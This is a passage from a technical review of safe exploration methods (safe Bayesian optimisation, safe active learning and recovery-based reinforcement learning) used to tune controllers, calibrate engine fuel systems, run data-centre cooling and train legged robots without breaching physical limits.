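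With B = 2, sensor noise σ = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, the proven formula above gives a multiplier of about 3.6. The result is always larger than B, so the theorem does not justify a multiplier of 2 if B is 2 or more.

Choosing B is harder. It must be at least as large as the true function's norm, the formal measure of its irregularity. Suppose the safety value is +1 at one setting and −1 at another, and the kernel gives each setting a similarity of 1 to itself. If the similarity between the two settings is ρ, any function through both points has a norm of at least √(2 / (1 − ρ)). This minimum is 1.4 for unrelated settings, 2 for a similarity of 0.5 and 4.5 for 0.9, so a change of sign over a short distance requires a large norm.

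Measurements can therefore show that the norm is at least a certain size, but they can't rule out a larger one, because the function might have a sharp dip between two trials. Ordinary engineering knowledge doesn't help much either. An engineer may know how quickly a motor heats up when a gain increases, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to turn such facts into an upper limit on the norm.

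Fiedler, Menn and colleagues tested both problems on artificial functions in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). With rule-of-thumb multipliers, the true function sometimes went well outside the bounds, even in fairly easy cases. They then built Real-β-SafeOpt, which uses a newer proven bound. It stayed safe and performed well when B was valid, with bounds only slightly wider than the usual ones, but it had significant safety violations when B was too small.

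These results prove that the failures can happen, but they don't show how often a constant of 2 fails on real machines, where engineers can compensate with a cautious kernel. Berkenkamp and colleagues did this on the drone by assuming that a small change in gain might change performance a lot. But then the safety of the run depends on the engineer's judgement about the kernel and little on the theorem.

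### Using only a Lipschitz bound

Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. The Gaussian process still helps choose the next trial, but it no longer decides what is safe. A setting qualifies only if some measurement satisfies

measured safety value − largest possible noise − L × distance ≥ 0.

The engineer can then adjust β to make learning faster without affecting safety.

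Suppose L is 2 per unit of gain and the noise is at most 0.05. A trial at a gain of 1.0 gives a safety value of 0.6, so the true value is at least 0.55. It cannot fall below zero within a distance of 0.55 / 2 = 0.275, which certifies gains up to 1.275. A trial at 1.275 gives 0.3. The true value there is at least 0.25, which certifies another 0.125 and extends the safe range to 1.4.

If the true bound is 4, the first measurement justifies going only to 1.1375. At 1.275 the safety value could be as low as 0.55 − 4 × 0.275 = −0.55, so the next trial could be a serious violation. Even if that trial gives 0.3 as before, the value at 1.4 could still be 0.25 − 4 × 0.125 = −0.25. The two readings would not reveal the mistake, because they are consistent with a slope of about 1.1, well below the assumed limit of 2.

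A trial at the edge of the certified range is a poor way to check L. If L is correct, the true safety value there is at least zero, so only a violation can prove L wrong. A trial halfway to the edge can reveal an error in L before a violation occurs. At a gain of 1.1375, the true value should be at least 0.275, so a reading below 0.225 would show that L is too small. If the safety value fell by 4 per unit of gain, the reading would be at most 0.15, while the true value would still be at least zero. Taking half steps for the first few trials is a precaution that slows the expansion only slightly.

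LoSBO also needs a firm limit on sensor noise, and many sensors don't have one. If the noise follows a normal distribution and 0.05 is three standard deviations, about one reading in 740 will be too high by more than 0.05.

Researchers disagree about whether L is easier to choose than the kernel. Berkenkamp and colleagues removed L from their practical algorithm because they found it hard to define a suitable value and considered the kernel more intuitive. Fiedler and colleagues reply that control engineers often work with Lipschitz bounds and can derive them from physics or a detailed simulation, though they add that users must judge each case. The answer probably depends on the signal. The heat in a winding follows a known law, so a bound on its rate of change is plausible. A bound is much harder to set for a controller close to instability, because a small increase in gain can turn a fading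 oscillation into a growing one.

In tests on artificial functions, LoSBO stayed safe and performed better than the other SafeOpt variants on several classes of function, but the researchers knew each function's true L.

### Estimating the missing number from data

Other researchers accept the criticism but keep the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from measurements and lets it differ between regions, so that one irregular region doesn't make the learner cautious everywhere. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach and proves a guarantee for it.

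Their software generates many random functions that agree with the measurements so far but vary freely elsewhere. It calculates the norm of each function and uses one of the largest as B. With few measurements, the functions differ widely and the estimate is conservative. As data accumulate, the functions become more alike and the estimate tightens. A small neural network makes a separate estimate, which can only raise B.

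The theorem determines how many random functions the method needs. Using 64 or more gives 99 percent confidence that B is large enough with a probability of at least 90 percent. If the usual confidence bounds hold with 99 percent probability, the guarantee for the whole run is 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89 percent. That may be enough for a laboratory pendulum but would be low for an expensive machine. Using more random functions can raise the guarantee but requires more computation.

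All this assumes that the true function's norm is like another random draw from the same source as the norms of the generated functions. An engineer can't check that on the machine. If a drive has a narrow resonance and the random functions rarely contain anything so sharp, B will be too small. The method therefore replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a family of functions. The new guess is more informative because the family adapts to the data, but it is still a guess. Tokmak and colleagues report better safety and performance than existing methods in tests that included simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum.

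*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) aims to limit the number of unsafe trials rather than avoid them all. This suits limits on overshoot or energy use, where an occasional violation does no harm, but not limits that keep the machine from breaking. Gaussian process bounds remain the usual choice. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) describes the common approach as restricting trials to regions that a Gaussian process model shows to be safe with high probability.

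### Violations on industrial machines

*Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (Khosravi, König and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the model's settings matter. The researchers simulated one axis of a grinding machine and tuned two gains for 50 trials, after 15 initial measurements. When the software fitted the kernel to the initial data, SafeOpt had a median of 5 violations. The researchers then assumed more variation over shorter distances, which made the model less certain about untried gains, and the median fell to zero. The final value of the cost function, where lower is better, rose by less than 3 percent, a small loss for avoiding the violations. This result supports the decision of Berkenkamp and colleagues to fix the kernel before the experiment.

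The competing method was constrained Bayesian optimisation, which multiplies the expected improvement at each setting by the probability of meeting the constraint, so it can still choose risky settings. An expected improvement of 10 with a 50 percent chance of staying within the limit scores 5, which beats an almost certainly safe improvement of 4. Even so, this method had a median of only one violation and reached the lowest cost. The best controller gains in this simulation were far from the constraint boundary, so its search seldom led there, whereas SafeOpt tried gains near the boundary to enlarge its safe set.

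On the real machine, Khosravi and colleagues combined constrained optimisation with a separate safeguard. They raised each gain in turn until vibration in the position error crossed a threshold, then limited the optimiser to gains below 75 percent of those values. This scan took 26 experiments, the initial measurements took 15 and the optimisation took only 5. The overshoot when the axis reached its working position fell by half. Most of the safety came from the scan, but because the scan has to cross the vibration threshold, it suits only machines that tolerate brief vibration.

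The margin also allowed for the loads that grinding adds, which are absent during tuning. Without it, the best gains lay right at the limit of the permitted range and could have become unsafe in use.

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report how many safety violations occurred on hardware, which few studies do. They used an algorithm called SafeCtrlBO to tune six gains of an electric motor's speed controller, in five runs of 100 trials. The best controller reduced overshoot from 11.8 to less than 1 radian per second and settled slightly faster than the original.

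SafeCtrlBO and one of the two SafeOpt-style algorithms that the researchers tested for comparison each crossed a threshold 39 times. The other algorithm did so 61 times. Most of these violations involved poor performance and a few involved excessive steady-state error, neither of which threatened the motor. The researchers report no violation of the hard limit, which restricts the energy of the control signal to prevent excessive current. That result is stronger evidence of safety if the trials came close to the limit.

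But the five runs had 39 violations, an average of nearly eight each, whereas under the theory a run should, with high probability, have none. Sensor noise may have pushed some readings below a threshold, but so many violations suggest that the confidence bounds were too narrow for this machine. In simulations of problems with two, six and ten settings, the same algorithm had no violations in 100 runs of each. The real motor was also subject to changes in temperature, load and timing. Wang and colleagues accept that safety in practice depends on valid bounds, and also recommend physical interlocks and emergency shutdowns. They warn that safe Bayesian optimisation should not be the only protection on a drone, where one bad controller can cause a crash.

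### Safe settings on the far side of a gap

SafeOpt expands its range from settings already known to be safe, so it can't cross an unsafe gap. Suppose it starts with gains from 1.0 to 1.4, which are safe. Gains from 1.4 to 1.8 make the machine oscillate, and gains from 1.8 to 2.2 are safe again and perform better. With a valid Lipschitz bound, the distance SafeOpt can certify as safe shrinks to zero as the readings approach the safety threshold near a gain of 1.4, so it never tries a gain of 2.0.

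GoSafe, which Baumann and colleagues introduced in 2021, can reach such settings because it monitors the machine during each trial. SafeOpt uses only one result per signal from each trial and cannot intervene once the trial has begun. GoSafe also learns the states from which a known safe controller can take over. It can then start a trial at a gain of 2.0 and switch to the known controller if the machine comes close to leaving those states. If the trial finishes without a switch, the new gain becomes a starting point for further expanding the safe range.

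The original GoSafe has to learn about states and settings together, which becomes impractical for a machine with many joints. Sukhija and colleagues developed GoSafeOpt to reduce that burden, and used it on a robot arm that would have been too complex for GoSafe. Both methods need fast, reliable measurements of the machine's state and a fallback that works in the middle of a movement, so they are unsuitable for trials that can't be interrupted, such as a jump.

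### Why a handful of settings is the usual limit

The first difficulty is computing time, because SafeOpt in its standard form checks every candidate combination of gains in every round. The drone study used 100 values for each of two gains, or 10,000 combinations. At that resolution, six gains would have a trillion.

Zagorowska, König and colleagues measured the effect on a precision motion stage, a motorised platform for very accurate positioning, in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023). They tuned four gains and measured for 1.2 seconds in each trial. The error in the table below is the average position error on a common scale, measured at ten positions after tuning.

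| Tuning method | Position error | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in automatic tuner | 52.6 | 2 minutes |
| SafeOpt with a grid | 136.7 | 253 minutes for 50 trials |
| SafeOpt without a grid | 23.3 | 37 minutes for 100 trials |
| GoOSE | 31.7 | 18 minutes for 100 trials |

With a grid, the calculation eventually took 20 minutes per trial, and the researchers stopped halfway. Finding settings that could enlarge the safe set took most of that time, because the software has to add an imaginary measurement at each safe setting and update the model. The grid-free version searches for promising points directly and checks far fewer of them. The controller gains it found reduced the error by 56 percent compared with the built-in tuner. GoOSE, a related algorithm, is faster because it spends less effort on enlarging the safe set. Zagorowska and colleagues do not report the number of violations,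 so their experiment supports claims about speed and precision but not about safety.

A faster search may also certify much less of the safe range. In a simulation with three gains, the grid-free version certified 31 percent of the range when it drew 100 random points to start its search, but only 0.3 percent when it drew 700. With more points, the search started closer to the initial safe set and stayed there. The final gains were equally good, so a search can tune a controller well even if it certifies little of the safe range.

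SafeCtrlBO saves time by considering only settings near the edge of the safe set when expanding that set. This cut the calculation time for each trial on the motor from about 48 seconds to 28. The shortcut assumes that uncertainty grows towards the edge, which isn't always true when there are many measurements.

The number of trials is harder to reduce than the computing time. A Gaussian process can only certify settings fairly close to its data, and the space between measurements grows quickly with each added gain. Wang and colleagues derive how many trials are enough to cover the safe region. Suppose the engineer wants to halve the initial uncertainty everywhere in a region five length-scales wide in every direction, where a length-scale is the distance over which the kernel's similarity fades. Without sensor noise, their formula gives 225 trials for two gains and 244 million for six. Fewer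 trials may be enough to cover the region, and the motor needed only 100 per run to find good gains. Even so, exploring the whole safe range of a six-gain controller on hardware appears impractical.

Extra assumptions about the function can reduce the number of trials. SafeCtrlBO uses an additive kernel, which treats the function as a sum of effects from single gains, pairs of gains and larger groups. If only single-gain effects mattered, testing ten values of each of two gains would take 19 trials instead of 100, because the results for one gain would apply at every value of the other. Wang and colleagues designed the method for roughly 6 to 20 settings. On the motor they included all groups of up to six gains, which makes 63 terms and loses much of the reduction in trials. A model with fewer terms learns faster but can be dangerously overconfident. For example, two gains may each be harmless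 when raised alone but make the machine unstable when raised together, and a model without pair terms would classify that untested combination as safe.

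## Exploring test benches and cooling plants

Tuning a controller requires finding only one good combination of gains, but calibrating an engine on a test bench requires a model that predicts the engine's behaviour across its operating range, including close to its limits. Active learning reduces the number of measurements needed by using the data collected so far to choose the most informative next one. Safe active learning also requires that the next measurement be likely to keep the safety signals within bounds.

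Researchers at Bosch developed much of this method for the fuel systems of petrol engines. A pump pushes fuel into a pipe called the rail, and injectors release it into the cylinders. Engine speed and the pump command strongly affect the rail pressure, and some combinations can raise it enough to cause damage. Engineers know the maximum pressure but not which combinations exceed it. They can't work this out from the actuators' limits because, as *Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2025) points out, an engine's safe range is not linked to the ranges of its actuators.

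### Twenty-five measurements on a test car

In *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System* (2016), Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues adapted an algorithm from *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2015) and tested it on a car with a 1.4-litre engine. The algorithm's developers intended it for technical systems such as combustion engines and gas turbines, and demonstrated it on an inverted-pendulum task. An automatic cut-out can interrupt a measurement if the pressure gets too high, but Schillinger and colleagues note that even an interrupted attempt stresses the engine, wastes measuring time and may cause an emergency shutdown.

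Their software fits two Gaussian processes. One predicts the rail pressure, and the other predicts a safety value,

1 − pressure / maximum pressure,

which is 0.1 at 90 percent of the maximum and negative above it. The software measures next where the pressure model is most uncertain, among the settings that the safety model considers safe enough.

An engine can't jump from one setting to another, and a straight path between two safe settings may cross an unsafe region. The car therefore returned to a central safe setting before each new measurement. The software also checked several points along the path from there to the new setting. This works if every straight line from the central setting to a safe setting stays within the safe region.

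Fitting the safety model's length-scale is the riskiest part. If early data make the length-scale too long, the model extends the safe region too far. Schillinger and colleagues capped the length-scale at a quarter of each input's range for the first 10 measurements and at half for the next 10. In simulation, they compared this with fitting the length-scale once, to initial points in a region that an expert knew to be safe. The table gives averages over ten runs of 25 measurements each.

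| How the software set the length-scale | Unsafe points per run | Model error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once to 5 initial points | 14.7 | 0.590 |
| Fitted once to 12 initial points | 1.2 | 0.038 |
| Fitted once to 20 initial points | 0.1 | 0.134 |
| Refitted during the run, with caps | 0.8 | 0.039 |

With only five initial points, most of the later measurements were unsafe. Twenty initial points made the run very safe but left only five measurements for exploring. The capped version did about as well as the best of the others and didn't need an expert to define a safe region first.

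In two runs of 25 measurements each on the car, only one point was unsafe, and it was close to the constraint boundary. The final safety model classified 93 percent of the safe test settings as safe, and none of the unsafe ones. The pressure model was slightly less accurate than one built from evenly spread measurements, with an error of 0.70 against 0.62, but an evenly spread plan ignores the pressure limit. These results come from real hardware, but the evidence is limited, since one violation in 50 measurements is compatible with a true rate from below 0.1 percent to about 10 percent.

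### Choosing a whole ramp

Steady-state measurements don't show how the pressure responds while the driver accelerates. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024) extends the method to inputs that change over time. The paper first appeared in 2018, and the 2024 version corrects one theorem and several of the results.

The pressure model takes seven inputs: the engine speed now and at the three previous steps, and the pump command now, one step ago and three steps ago. Each trial is a ramp, in which speed and pump command move in a straight line to new values over five steps. A ramp starts where the last one ended, so the software chooses only each ramp's end point.

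A second Gaussian process predicts the safety value

z = 1 − exp((pressure − 18) / λ),

where pressure is in megapascals (MPa), 18 MPa is the threshold, and λ sets how sharply z falls near it. With λ at 2 MPa, z is 0.98 at 10 MPa, 0.63 at 16, zero at 18 and −0.65 at 19. Pressure changes far below the threshold therefore hardly affect z, while changes near it matter a great deal.

The software accepts a ramp only if all five safety values are likely to be at least zero together:

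probability that z₁, …, z₅ ≥ 0 is greater than 1 − α.

The risk of the whole ramp depends on how the risks at its five points are related, so checking each point separately is not enough. If each point has a 1 percent risk, the ramp's risk is 4.9 percent when the points fail independently but only 1 percent when they always fail together. The Gaussian process predicts how the five values vary together, so the software can estimate the ramp's risk by drawing many random sets of the five values from the model and counting the sets in which any value is below zero.

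Among the acceptable ramps, the software picks the one with the most informative set of measurements. It compares ramps by the determinant of the matrix of predicted variances and covariances, which measures the model's joint uncertainty about all the points on a ramp. For two points with the same variance v and correlation ρ, the determinant is v²(1 − ρ²). Suppose the points on one ramp each have a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.95, giving a determinant of 1.56, while those on another each have a variance of 3 and a correlation of 0.5, giving 6.75. The second ramp is more informative, even though each of its points is less uncertain, because the second measurement on the first ramp would largely repeat the first.

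For the fuel-injection test, Zimmer and colleagues began with 25 ramps around a safe point that an expert had chosen, then let the algorithm explore 250 more. They ran the test five times. The algorithm modelled the pressure more accurately and mapped the safe region faster than a method that picked ramps at random from those passing the same safety check.

These ramps almost certainly ran on a mathematical model of the injection system, although the paper describes how a physical system would interrupt an unsafe ramp. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024), in *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, use the same example and state that a formula calculates the rail pressure from the same seven inputs. The test on the car is therefore better evidence about hardware, but it covers only steady settings. Schillinger later studied changing inputs in a dissertation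 that emphasises measurements on real engines, with the software learning the model during the measurements.

### Dividing a risk budget among 250 ramps

Zimmer and colleagues prove a simple rule for choosing α. To keep the chance of any violation in N ramps below δ, the engineer sets

α = δ / N.

Dividing a 5 percent chance of failure equally among 250 ramps allows 0.05 / 250 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percent, per ramp. This keeps the total within 5 percent because the chance that at least one ramp fails can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. That bound holds even though each ramp depends on the results of those before it.

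Limiting the chance of a violation at a single point to 0.02 percent requires a margin of about 3.5 standard deviations. The common choice of two standard deviations would allow nearly six violations in 250 trials.

The proof assumes that the safety model's uncertainty estimates are correct, and the risk budget is very sensitive to errors in them. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the estimate, a margin of 3.54 estimated standard deviations is only 2.36 true ones, and the risk per trial rises from 0.02 to 0.91 percent. If all 250 trials used the smallest permitted margin and violations were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be about 90 percent instead of 5.

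The published fuel-injection comparison allowed far more risk than this budget. The corrected version appears to set α at 0.8, where the original had 0.5, so a ramp needed only a 20 percent predicted chance of being safe. The results show that the algorithm explores efficiently, but they don't test whether it can keep to a strict limit.

Even this loose requirement restricts the algorithm, because the safety model assumes at first that unexplored settings are unsafe. It starts with a guess for z of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives an unexplored setting a 2.3 percent chance of being safe, below the required 20 percent. But if fitting the model to data raised the standard deviation to 5, the chance would be 34 percent and the same setting would pass. Some protection is clearly necessary, since more than 40 percent of trials on an artificial test function were unsafe when the researchers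 switched the safety check off.

A second theorem, on learning speed, shows that the average volume of uncertainty shrinks at least in proportion to (log n)ᵈ⁺¹ / n, where n is the number of ramps and d is the number of model inputs. With seven inputs, this expression grows until n reaches about 3,000, so it gives no guarantee for an experiment with 250 ramps. The correction also narrowed the theorem, which now compares only ramps with the same starting point.

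### Faster checks for strict limits

Checking a small α by random sampling takes many samples. If the risk is 0.02 percent, 5,000 random versions of a ramp contain one failure on average. Estimating the risk to within about 10 percent takes around 500,000 versions, and the software has to repeat the calculation for every candidate ramp while the test bench waits.

Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, reduce this computation in two ways. Their software stops sampling as soon as a ramp is clearly safe or clearly unsafe. It also uses a mathematical inequality to bound the probability of rare, extreme values from typical values, which are much easier to estimate.

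For each random version of the ramp, the software finds the largest shortfall below the predicted safety value, as a fraction of that prediction. A shortfall of 1 means that the safety value has reached zero. If m is the median of these largest shortfalls and s is the largest standard deviation of the shortfall along the ramp, the risk is at most

1 − Φ((1 − m) / s),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With m and s both at 0.2, the risk is at most 1 − Φ(4), or about 0.003 percent. A few hundred samples can give a good estimate of a median, whereas a direct estimate of such a small risk would take millions.

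Tebbe and colleagues tested this on the simulated injection system and gave each method the same computing time. The table shows averages over ten runs. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the number of unsafe measurements per ramp explored.

| Permitted risk per ramp | Method | Ramps explored | Unsafe points | Unsafe points per ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ordinary sampling | 12.7 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
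| 10% | Combined fast method | 72.7 | 9.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | Ordinary sampling | 12.5 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | Combined fast method | 134.3 | 10.8 | 0.08 |

At the strict setting, the fast method explored more than ten times as many ramps. Its pressure model's error was about 7 percent lower, and its safety model classified 62 percent of settings correctly instead of 50 percent.

The safety results are much worse than the permitted risk would imply. At 0.1 percent per ramp, 134 ramps should include 0.13 unsafe ramps on average, but the runs averaged 10.8 unsafe points. Even if every unsafe ramp contributed five unsafe points, there would be about two unsafe ramps per run, roughly 16 times the permitted number.

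The fast calculation probably did not cause the unsafe points, since ordinary sampling produced about as many per ramp. Making the limit a hundred times stricter reduced the rate under the fast method by only about a third. Both findings suggest that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates for the injection system were too small, and calculating the risk more precisely cannot correct that. On a simpler artificial function with fixed kernel settings, the fast method averaged only 0.3 unsafe points in about 65 ramps at the same strict limit.

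### When the machine changes over time

Sensors get dirty, parts wear and the weather changes, so a setting that was safe in spring may be unsafe in August. A Gaussian process can allow for this if time is one of its inputs, because old measurements then gradually lose their influence. With a squared-exponential kernel and a length-scale of 30 days, a measurement from 60 days ago has a similarity of 0.14 to one taken today. The model is then almost as uncertain about that setting as if nobody had measured it. The estimated safe set therefore shrinks unless the machine keeps taking new measurements.

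Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer also have the software choose the next measurement that most reduces the average uncertainty over the whole range, now and at future times. The usual choice is the most uncertain setting, which often lies at the edge of the range, where a measurement reveals little about the rest.

They tested it on two artificial systems, starting from 8 measurements and adding 100. In one, the output and the safe region rotated with a period of about 12.6 steps, and more than 99.5 percent of measurements were safe. In the other, a steady drift roughly halved the safe region and increased the range of the output more than 150-fold. In that system, 96.2 to 96.5 percent of measurements were safe, against a target of 97.7 percent, so a run had between three and four violations instead of about two.

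The researchers say the true risk can exceed the nominal one because of how the algorithm chooses settings. The 97.7 percent applies to a setting drawn at random, but the algorithm searches for uncertain settings that barely pass the safety test. Some of them pass only because the safety model is wrong there.

In the simulated injection system, the new rule reached the same accuracy after 250 steps as the usual rule did after 1,000. It also kept 99.2 percent of measurements within the limit, compared with 97.5 percent for the usual rule, which amounts to 8 violations per 1,000 steps instead of 25. Either rate might be acceptable on a test bench with a fast pressure cut-out, but not on a machine that breaks at its first violation.

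### Training the explorer in advance

Fitting Gaussian processes and searching for the next input can take several seconds per measurement, which is too slow for some machines. Li, Toussaint and colleagues do most of the calculation beforehand in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (2025). They train a neural network on many artificial systems, each with a random output function and a random safety function that is usually safe near the centre. The trained network then takes the measurements from a new machine and directly outputs the next setting to try.

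During training, each choice earns a score of

information − ln(max(0.05, probability of being unsafe)).

Reducing the risk from 50 to 5 percent improves the score by 2.3, but reducing it below 5 percent has no further effect. Without this floor, the network could keep improving its score by making safe choices even safer, and would stop exploring.

On a seven-input version of the injection system, the network took less than 0.1 seconds per choice, while the fastest Gaussian process method took about 8.4 seconds but produced a slightly better model. More than 95 percent of the network's choices were safe on every task. The tests used artificial functions and stored data, so no machine was at risk. Each task was run only five times.

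The method has no theoretical safety guarantee. Li and colleagues argue that the guarantees of other methods depend on well-chosen kernel settings, which engineers rarely have. The overconfident models in the study by Tebbe and colleagues support that point. But a 5 percent risk per measurement would allow 12 or 13 violations in 250 trials, so the method needs a bench that can stop a bad trial before it causes damage.

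### Random walks on a working server floor

A cooling plant can't stop for a calibration run, but its air temperatures change over minutes, which leaves more time to react than with an engine. Lu and colleagues had simulated exploration around a known safe action on one of Google's cooling units. In 2018, a Google team that included some of the same researchers explored on a working server floor.

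Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) describe the trial in *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*. Large air-handling units blow warm air from the servers over coils of chilled water and return it to the aisles. The software varied each unit's fan speed and the opening of its water valve. It mainly had to control the air temperature in the cold aisles and the difference in air pressure that keeps the air moving through the servers.

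For a few hours, each setting followed its own random walk. The software kept each setting within a range informed by past operation and limited how far it could move in one step. These two bounds needed no model of the plant, so they could protect the plant from the start. Separate random walks also avoid the problem of fan speeds and temperatures rising together, as they do in ordinary logs.

A random walk also moves the temperature more than independent random settings would, because its settings stay high or low for longer. In the earlier fan example, each step kept nine tenths of the temperature deviation and added b times the cut in fan speed. If the software drew a new cut between 0 and 5 percent at every step, the temperature would have a standard deviation of about 3.3b. If it held each cut long enough for the temperature to settle, the standard deviation would be 14.4b. A slow random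 walk would give a value between these two. Larger temperature movements make b easier to estimate but bring the temperature closer to its threshold, so the permitted range has to be safe even if a setting stays at its edge.

The team fitted a linear model to these data. It predicts the next temperatures and pressures as a weighted sum of recent readings, recent fan and valve settings, and outside influences such as the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. A program then used the model to plan the settings several steps ahead, updating the plan as new readings arrived.

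The new controller kept conditions on the server floor acceptable and ran more efficiently than the existing controllers, which adjusted each unit according to its own readings. This is strong evidence that a few hours of cautious exploration can be enough on real equipment. A linear model suits a plant that stays near its usual operating point, which helps, but a fuel system at the edge of its pressure limit is much less predictable.

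### Handing control back in two buildings

DeepMind, Google and Trane, which makes building-control systems, later ran trials in two commercial facilities (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). The learner chose settings for the equipment that produces chilled water and learned partly from records of how the existing controller had run the plant.

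The team distinguished limits on actions from limits on sensor readings. Software can enforce an action limit exactly. If the chilled-water setting must stay between 6 and 10 °C, the program never sends 5 °C. A limit on a sensor reading is harder to enforce because the reading also depends on the weather, the number of people in the building and the condition of the equipment. The learner has to predict the reading for each possible action and reject the actions that would probably break the limit.

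The learner therefore needs a margin for prediction errors. Suppose the water reaching the building must stay below 12 °C, and the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. Rejecting every action with a prediction above 11.2 °C leaves a margin of two standard deviations. If the learner makes a decision every few minutes and the predicted temperature is always 11.2 °C, the remaining 2.3 percent risk could still produce several violations a day.

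The buildings' old controller served as the learner's fallback, a good choice because it had already run the same equipment. A building also warms slowly, so the old controller can usually take over after a bad reading in time to prevent harm, which would not be true of a fast robot arm.

In the trials, the learner saved about 9 percent of energy at one site and 13 percent at the other compared with the existing control, so it was useful under real operating limits. But these savings don't measure how often a sensor reading crossed its threshold, and a plant could save energy partly by running closer to its limits.

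### Correcting commands in a simulated data centre

*Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method from Rui Tan's group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The learner keeps exploring while software corrects its commands. It first imitates an existing controller so that it starts with reasonable behaviour. After that, a thermal model predicts the temperature each command would produce, and the software changes the command only as much as needed to keep the predicted temperature within its limit.

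The correction resembles the learned safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, but Tan's group fitted the thermal model only to records of safe operation and used the physics of heat to extend it to higher temperatures. The model needs this extension because the learner may propose commands that no operator has tried. The extension is also the method's weakest point, because the records contain no overheated rooms to check it against.

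The group compared the method with a learner that received a penalty for overheating. Correction reduced violations by 94.5 to 99 percent, depending on the cooling system and climate, but did not eliminate them. The corrected learner also used 22.7 to 26.6 percent less total power than conventional control.

All of these results come from simulation. The power savings look much larger than those in the two real buildings, but the baselines differ and the simulated plant had no faulty sensors or worn valves. A real server room would need a margin for errors in the thermal model, which would reduce the savings.

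## Training a whole control policy on the real machine

A neural network policy has far too many adjustable numbers for the tuning methods described earlier. Even a small network with 45 inputs, two layers of 64 units and two outputs has more than 7,000 weights, and changing one weight changes the machine's behaviour in many situations. SafeOpt certifies combinations of gains one at a time, but nobody can do that with so many weights. Researchers therefore let the weights change freely and check what the policy does, usually with a second, cautious policy ready to take over.

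Danger can also build up over a run. A policy that acts 60 times a second makes 600 decisions in ten seconds. If each decision had an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a violation, the chance of at least one violation during the run would be 45 percent. Errors in a learned model also grow, because each predicted step starts from the previous prediction. The software therefore has to judge both whether an action is safe and whether the machine could still finish the run safely after it.

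The thermal policies described earlier learned by trial and error in simulation, and the air hockey robot relied on equations that engineers supplied. The main methods in this section learn how a machine responds from the real machine itself.

### Recovery policies for legged robots

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot at Google with two policies in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*. A learner policy practised the task, and a recovery policy, trained to regain stability as fast as possible, took over when the robot was close to falling. The team defined a "safety trigger set" of states, such as a low or steeply tilted body, from which the recovery policy could still prevent a fall.

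If the learner gets control back as soon as the robot leaves the trigger set, it may send the robot straight back in, and control keeps switching between the two policies. To prevent this, the software used a simplified model of the robot's motion to predict the robot's next few states under the learner. It returned control only if the predicted states were all outside the trigger set.

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports training a legged robot for 115 minutes. The robot never fell while learning an energy-saving gait and a narrow "catwalk", but fell four times while learning to balance on two diagonal legs. Use of the recovery policy dropped from 20 percent to almost zero in the energy-saving task, but only from about 82.5 to 67.5 percent in the balancing task. The balancing policy had also trained in simulation first. This was a strong result for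 its time, but it depended on a trigger set that the team had fine-tuned on the real robot while a random policy controlled it. That stage is risky too, because it means looking for the states from which the recovery policy can only just save the robot.

Recovery policies also complicate learning. When the recovery policy acted in place of the learner, the Google software still stored the learner's proposed action and subtracted a penalty from the reward. Suppose the learner proposes a step forward, but the recovery policy steps sideways and saves the robot. The good outcome, less the penalty, is then recorded as the result of a step forward, even though the robot stepped sideways.

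*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) corrects this for proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning method. Its update changes the probabilities only of actions the learner actually took. Rewards collected during a recovery still count towards the learner's earlier actions, so the learner can learn which movements tend to end in a rescue.

In simulation, with ten random seeds per robot, their method caused 21 to 255 times fewer falls during training than the standard method. These counts apply only if a recovery policy already exists. On one simulated robot, 8.7 percent of recovery attempts still ended in a fall. The researchers did not test the method on hardware.

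### When SOOPER hands over control

Wendl and colleagues replace the hand-tuned trigger with a running forecast of cost. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that performs poorly but stays within a cost budget. This policy can come from a simulator or recorded data. The learner's policy controls the machine until the forecast shows a risk of exceeding the budget, and then the cautious policy takes over.

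The forecast comes from an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained to predict the machine's next state from the same kind of data. Where data are plentiful, their predictions tend to be close together. For example, five networks might predict that a car's speed will be 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 metres per second, which gives a standard deviation of 0.06. For a manoeuvre the car has never performed, they might predict 1.2, 1.8, 2.3, 2.6 and 3.1, with a standard deviation of 0.65. SOOPER uses this spread as its measure of uncertainty.

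The software then estimates the future cost of taking the proposed action and following the cautious policy from then on. It adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

pessimistic future cost = E[ Σ γᵗ (cost + λ × disagreement) ].

The learner keeps control only if

cost so far + pessimistic future cost < budget,

with both costs discounted to the start of the run.

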